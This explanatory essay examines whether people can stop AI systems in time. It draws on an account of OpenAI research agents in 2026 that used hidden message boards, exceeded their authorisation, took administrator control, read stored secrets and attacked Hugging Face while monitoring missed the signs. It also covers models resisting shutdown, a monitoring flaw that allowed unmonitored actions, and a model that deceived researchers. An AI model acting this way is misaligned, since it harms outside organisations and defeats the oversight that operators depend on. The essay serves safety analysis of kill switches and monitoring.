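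A forecast depends much more on why a model resists shutdown. Misunderstandings should become rarer as models get better at working out what people mean. Persistence may well increase, because companies want agents that work for longer without giving up. A wish to survive would be the most dangerous of the three, because it would be present in every job, remain after the job was finished, and give the model a reason to behave well in tests.

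In the discussion under the DeepMind post, a reader argued that persistence is dangerous even in an agent with no lasting wish to survive, because each time the agent starts a new job, it can work out that staying on will help it do the job. The reader added that people can include an instruction about shutdown, but the same kind of reasoning will suggest other unwelcome steps that nobody thought to forbid. One of the investigators replied that if people give a model its goal in words, they can also limit it in words, for example by saying that shutdown always comes first. The investigator was more worried about goals that training fixes in a model, because instructions might not override those.

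The investigator's view fits the shutdown tests, in which models usually complied when the instructions were clear. It fits the July attack less well, because many of the agents wrote that they had no authorisation and carried on anyway. Palisade adds that models' behaviour is less reliable evidence of their motives when they can detect a test.

Researchers could test the disagreement more directly by training a goal into a model instead of writing it in the instructions, then asking it to stop. Another reader of the DeepMind post suggested this, and Biyani and colleagues recommend something similar. If such a model ignored a clear and verified order, better-worded instructions would not be enough to control later systems.

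## Could people find and use the off switch in time?

Even a model that obeys every order to stop will carry on until someone gives the order. To stop a group of machines, people have to notice that something is wrong, identify every machine involved, reach all of them, and be willing to accept the losses from shutting them down. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026 is the best test so far of whether people can do this in time.

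### What people noticed, and when

OpenAI has published a dated account of its response, to which Wijk and colleagues add some details.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Used an improvised message board and reached the internet | An internal team at OpenAI saw some of this |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | On-call staff traced an alert to the hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
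| 4–6 July | Overloaded a shared service until it went down | OpenAI opened an inquiry on 5 July, found that agents had gained administrator control, closed the flaw and wiped the message board |
| 7–8 July | Set up new message boards | OpenAI restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
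| 19 July | Took over more of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI received an alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI discovered the link to Hugging Face |

People at OpenAI saw parts of the problem at least three times before the attack. They treated the July outage as an ordinary break-in, so they closed the flaw, cancelled the agents' credentials and let the tests resume without asking why the agents had exploited the flaw. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

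Most of the attacking agents suddenly stopped early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some unidentified outside process stopped them, because so many stopped at once, but OpenAI did not yet know that there was an attack to stop. Hugging Face ended the rest of the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

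Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then learned of its own role almost by accident. OpenAI's staff had found some stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so, because its attackers had used them.

The off switch worked. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on the afternoon of 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day. By 23 July, it reported that it had shut down everything running on that family of research models. But OpenAI took 22 days from the June alert to decide to use the switch. Even on 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between that day's alert and the first stop. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of one of the underlying machines.

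### Faster alarms

Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that OpenAI's earlier monitoring concentrated on the largest training runs and on models that staff used internally, and did not cover every workload that used tools. The new system inspects a model's internal activity at every word fragment the model produces and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators.

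OpenAI also changed what happens after an alarm. In June, the test continued because the staff on call saw no need to stop it. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, at any hour if the alert is severe. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company now knows what to look for, and the next group of agents may do something different. An hour can also be too long to wait before responding. On 11 July, 26 minutes passed between an agent first extracting internal data from a Hugging Face server and the company's credentials appearing on the message board. In August, OpenAI called for safeguards that work as fast as the agents do, and it is building a system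 that ends a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

Outsiders have found weaknesses in this monitoring too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research discovered a flaw that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards on its products, but the two groups had not verified this.

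Quicker alarms will probably mean more false ones, and people can suspect AI of causing failures it had nothing to do with. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), the US Homeland Security Secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that a superintelligence could be responsible, but the explanations that emerged included a router installation and a software bug. AI agents did cause the outage of OpenAI's internal service on 4 July, but its staff found the signs of a break-in only when they investigated the next day.

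### Finding everything that has to stop

Wiping the message board on 6 July deleted the agents' messages but did not stop agents from leaving more. The research model's agents had a new board about a day after the restart. OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks the first board existed, so the model may have learned to look for such a place. Stopping individual agents would have had the same weakness, because new agents would have run on the same model.

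OpenAI stopped all use of the research model and the models derived from it on 25 July. Four days later, it shut down one more saved version from the same family, which it had missed because little was running on it. Although OpenAI was searching its own computers, this second shutdown came nine days after it had linked the attack to its agents.

Machines can also leave behind means of access for others to use. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found stolen keys that earlier agents had stored, and used them to regain administrator control of the shared service. They did not need to be in contact with the earlier agents to do this. A complete shutdown therefore includes finding the passwords, programs and accounts that the machines have created. On 20 July alone, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had set up. By late October, its wider review had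 led it to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

A robot company would have an easier search in one way, because it can count its robots. But some will be in repair shops, in cupboards or with second-hand buyers. A stop command will not reach a robot that is switched off, and if an old version of the model is stored inside it, the robot may start up months later with the same fault.

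### One robot, a fleet and scattered copies

How hard these steps are depends on where the machine's reasoning takes place and who owns the computer.

| | One robot within reach | A fleet directed from a data centre | Copies on other people's computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Someone nearby sees it | Staff need records from many robots | The victims may be the first to know |
| Identifying | There is one machine | The company has a list, perhaps out of date | Nobody may know how many there are |
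| Reaching | A button on its body | A command over the network, or a shutdown at the data centre | The cooperation of every owner, or a court order |
| Cost | One unfinished job | Every job at once | Disruption for people who did nothing wrong |

A person standing next to a robot can press its button within seconds. If a fleet's operator took the full hour that OpenAI allows for an alert and a decision, a robot walking at 1.5 metres per second could cover 5.4 kilometres. Most robots would not walk off like that, and passers-by would probably notice one that did. But in a fleet of 10,000, a bystander pressing the button would stop only one robot.

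An operator who shuts down a model in a data centre removes the reasoning from every robot that depends on it, but not from robots that carry their own copy.

Copies on other people's computers are the hardest to stop. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. IBTimes UK reports that cybersecurity experts questioned how realistic this was, because the internet is fragmented and such a botnet would need a lot of resources. The largest models need far more computing power than an ordinary laptop has, so a hidden copy of one would probably have to run in a data centre, where an unexplained bill might reveal it.

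In July, the agents left programs and stolen data on other companies' machines, but the models that directed them ran on OpenAI's computers. Once OpenAI shut those models down, the programs on other machines stopped receiving new instructions. If the agents had copied the model itself to another company's servers, OpenAI would have needed that company's help to shut it down.

Open-weight models cannot be completely recalled, because their developers publish the numbers that make them up and anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. This can also help defenders. Hugging Face reportedly used an open-weight Chinese model to help end the attack, and a switch that stopped every copy of that model would have stopped Hugging Face's too.

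### Ten thousand robots and one command

Suppose a company has 10,000 robots and a stop command that works on each of them 99.9% of the time. If the failures are independent, an average of 10 robots (10,000 × 0.001) will keep moving. The chance that every robot stops is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000, so the company should expect to send people after a few. This is manageable if each robot confirms that it has stopped, since the company then knows which ones to send people after.

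The same 99.9% could come from a fault that all the robots share. For example, an expired security certificate might make every robot reject the command. If this happens once in every 1,000 commands, all 10,000 robots keep moving that time and all of them stop the other 999 times. The average is still ten robots per command, so both fleets could be advertised as equally reliable, even though people could manage ten moving robots and 10,000 would be a disaster.

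Testing would be unlikely to reveal the difference soon enough. To be 95% confident that a shared fault blocks fewer than one command in 1,000, the company would need to test the whole fleet about 3,000 times without a failure. At one test a week, this would take about 58 years.

A second way of stopping the robots helps much more, as long as it doesn't share the first one's faults. If it works 99% of the time and fails independently of the first, the average number of robots left moving in the first fleet falls from ten to 0.1, and the chance that the whole second fleet keeps moving falls from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. But two commands sent over the same network with the same certificate might fail together. OpenAI similarly concluded from what happened in July that security controls must be independent of one another.

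Engineers can also reverse the arrangement so that each robot needs fresh permission every minute and stops safely if none arrives. Blocking the signal then stops the fleet instead of letting it keep running. But an ordinary network failure would also stop the fleet, and some of the robots might be crossing a road at the time.

### A switch that attackers could use

A switch that can stop 10,000 robots at once is worth stealing, because an extortionist could use it to halt a city's deliveries and demand money to restart them. Someone who wanted to misuse the robots could disable the stop command first. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An attacker might use such credentials to interfere with an alarm before doing anything else.

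The company can reduce the damage from a stolen key by making the switch only able to stop robots, and by requiring someone on site to restart them. A thief could then stop the robots but could not make them move. This works well for robots that sort parcels, but less well for robots that help patients out of bed, because a false stop could hurt someone.

Dividing the key among several people makes theft harder but also makes a real emergency stop less reliable. Suppose three people hold keys, and each answers the phone at night nine times in ten. If any one of them can stop the fleet, someone will be available on 99.9% of nights. If two must agree, this falls to 97.2%, and if all three must agree, to 72.9%. A company worried only about theft might require all three, and then be unable to stop the fleet on more than a quarter of nights.

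### Would anyone be willing to press it?

Someone may find the right switch, have the authority to use it and still decide not to. Suppose an alarm suggests that the robots carrying medicines around a hospital have a dangerous fault. Stopping them would cost €50,000 in delays, while a real fault would cause €5 million in harm. If stopping the robots would prevent all of that harm, it is worth doing whenever the chance of a real fault exceeds 50,000 / 5,000,000, or 1%.

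Ten years later, the hospital has laid off its porters and arranged its wards around the robots. Stopping them now costs €2 million, so by the same reasoning the managers should wait until they are 40% sure. The robots are no better at resisting, and the switch is unchanged. This is roughly what Samuel Butler feared in 1863, when he suggested that people might already depend on machines too much to destroy them.

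The hospital can limit the disruption of stopping its robots by paying for preparations in advance. It could employ some porters, practise working without robots for a day every few months, and make it possible to stop the robots one ward at a time. Managers will be tempted to cut all of this, since in most years it looks like waste.

Fear of blame may also make the person on duty hesitate. Someone who halts a fleet at three in the morning because of a false alarm may have to explain it to an angry manager at nine. If they wait and the alarm turns out to be real, the blame is likely to be shared. OpenAI's new rule that staff should pause when in doubt helps, because they can cite it to justify the halt.

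### How willing was OpenAI?

OpenAI could shut down its research model with little disruption because only a few of its staff used it and no customer depended on it. Its later decisions caused more disruption.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its AI training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the largest planned training runs were still on hold, while smaller ones continued. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that tighter security had caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research.

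In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. According to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, these agents escaped their restricted environments, reached the internet and found ways to communicate across the barriers between them. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It did not find an easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

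OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026).

By mid-November, OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models, with their internet access cut off, and had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before OpenAI's rival Anthropic was due to list its shares, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

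So a company under heavy commercial pressure was willing to stop for days or weeks, but it did not switch off anything the public relied on. It even launched two new models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the week after the September pause began. Nobody has yet had to decide, on evidence as unclear as the June alert, whether to shut down an AI system that runs a hospital's deliveries or a city's transport.

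### What the law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, will require many machines to have a way to bring them safely to a complete stop, and usually an emergency stop as well. The 2006 directive it replaces already requires emergency stops on most machines. The new regulation makes an exception if an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, which could matter for humanoid robots that fall over without power. It also requires mobile machines that work autonomously to let a supervisor stop them from a distance.

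Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems, a category that will not include every robot, to design them so that a person can oversee them and use a "stop" button or similar procedure to bring them to a halt in a safe state. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

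Makers of humanoids still have little detailed guidance on meeting such requirements, because the ISO standard for robots that need power to stay upright is not due until about May 2028. It will be voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. In the United States, lawmakers have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

The two EU laws mostly concern whether a person can stop a product, and neither sets a deadline for noticing that it needs to be stopped. The AI Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test. Most ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to sell, so the duty to provide a stop button would probably not have covered them. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public, so the exemption fits them less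 clearly.
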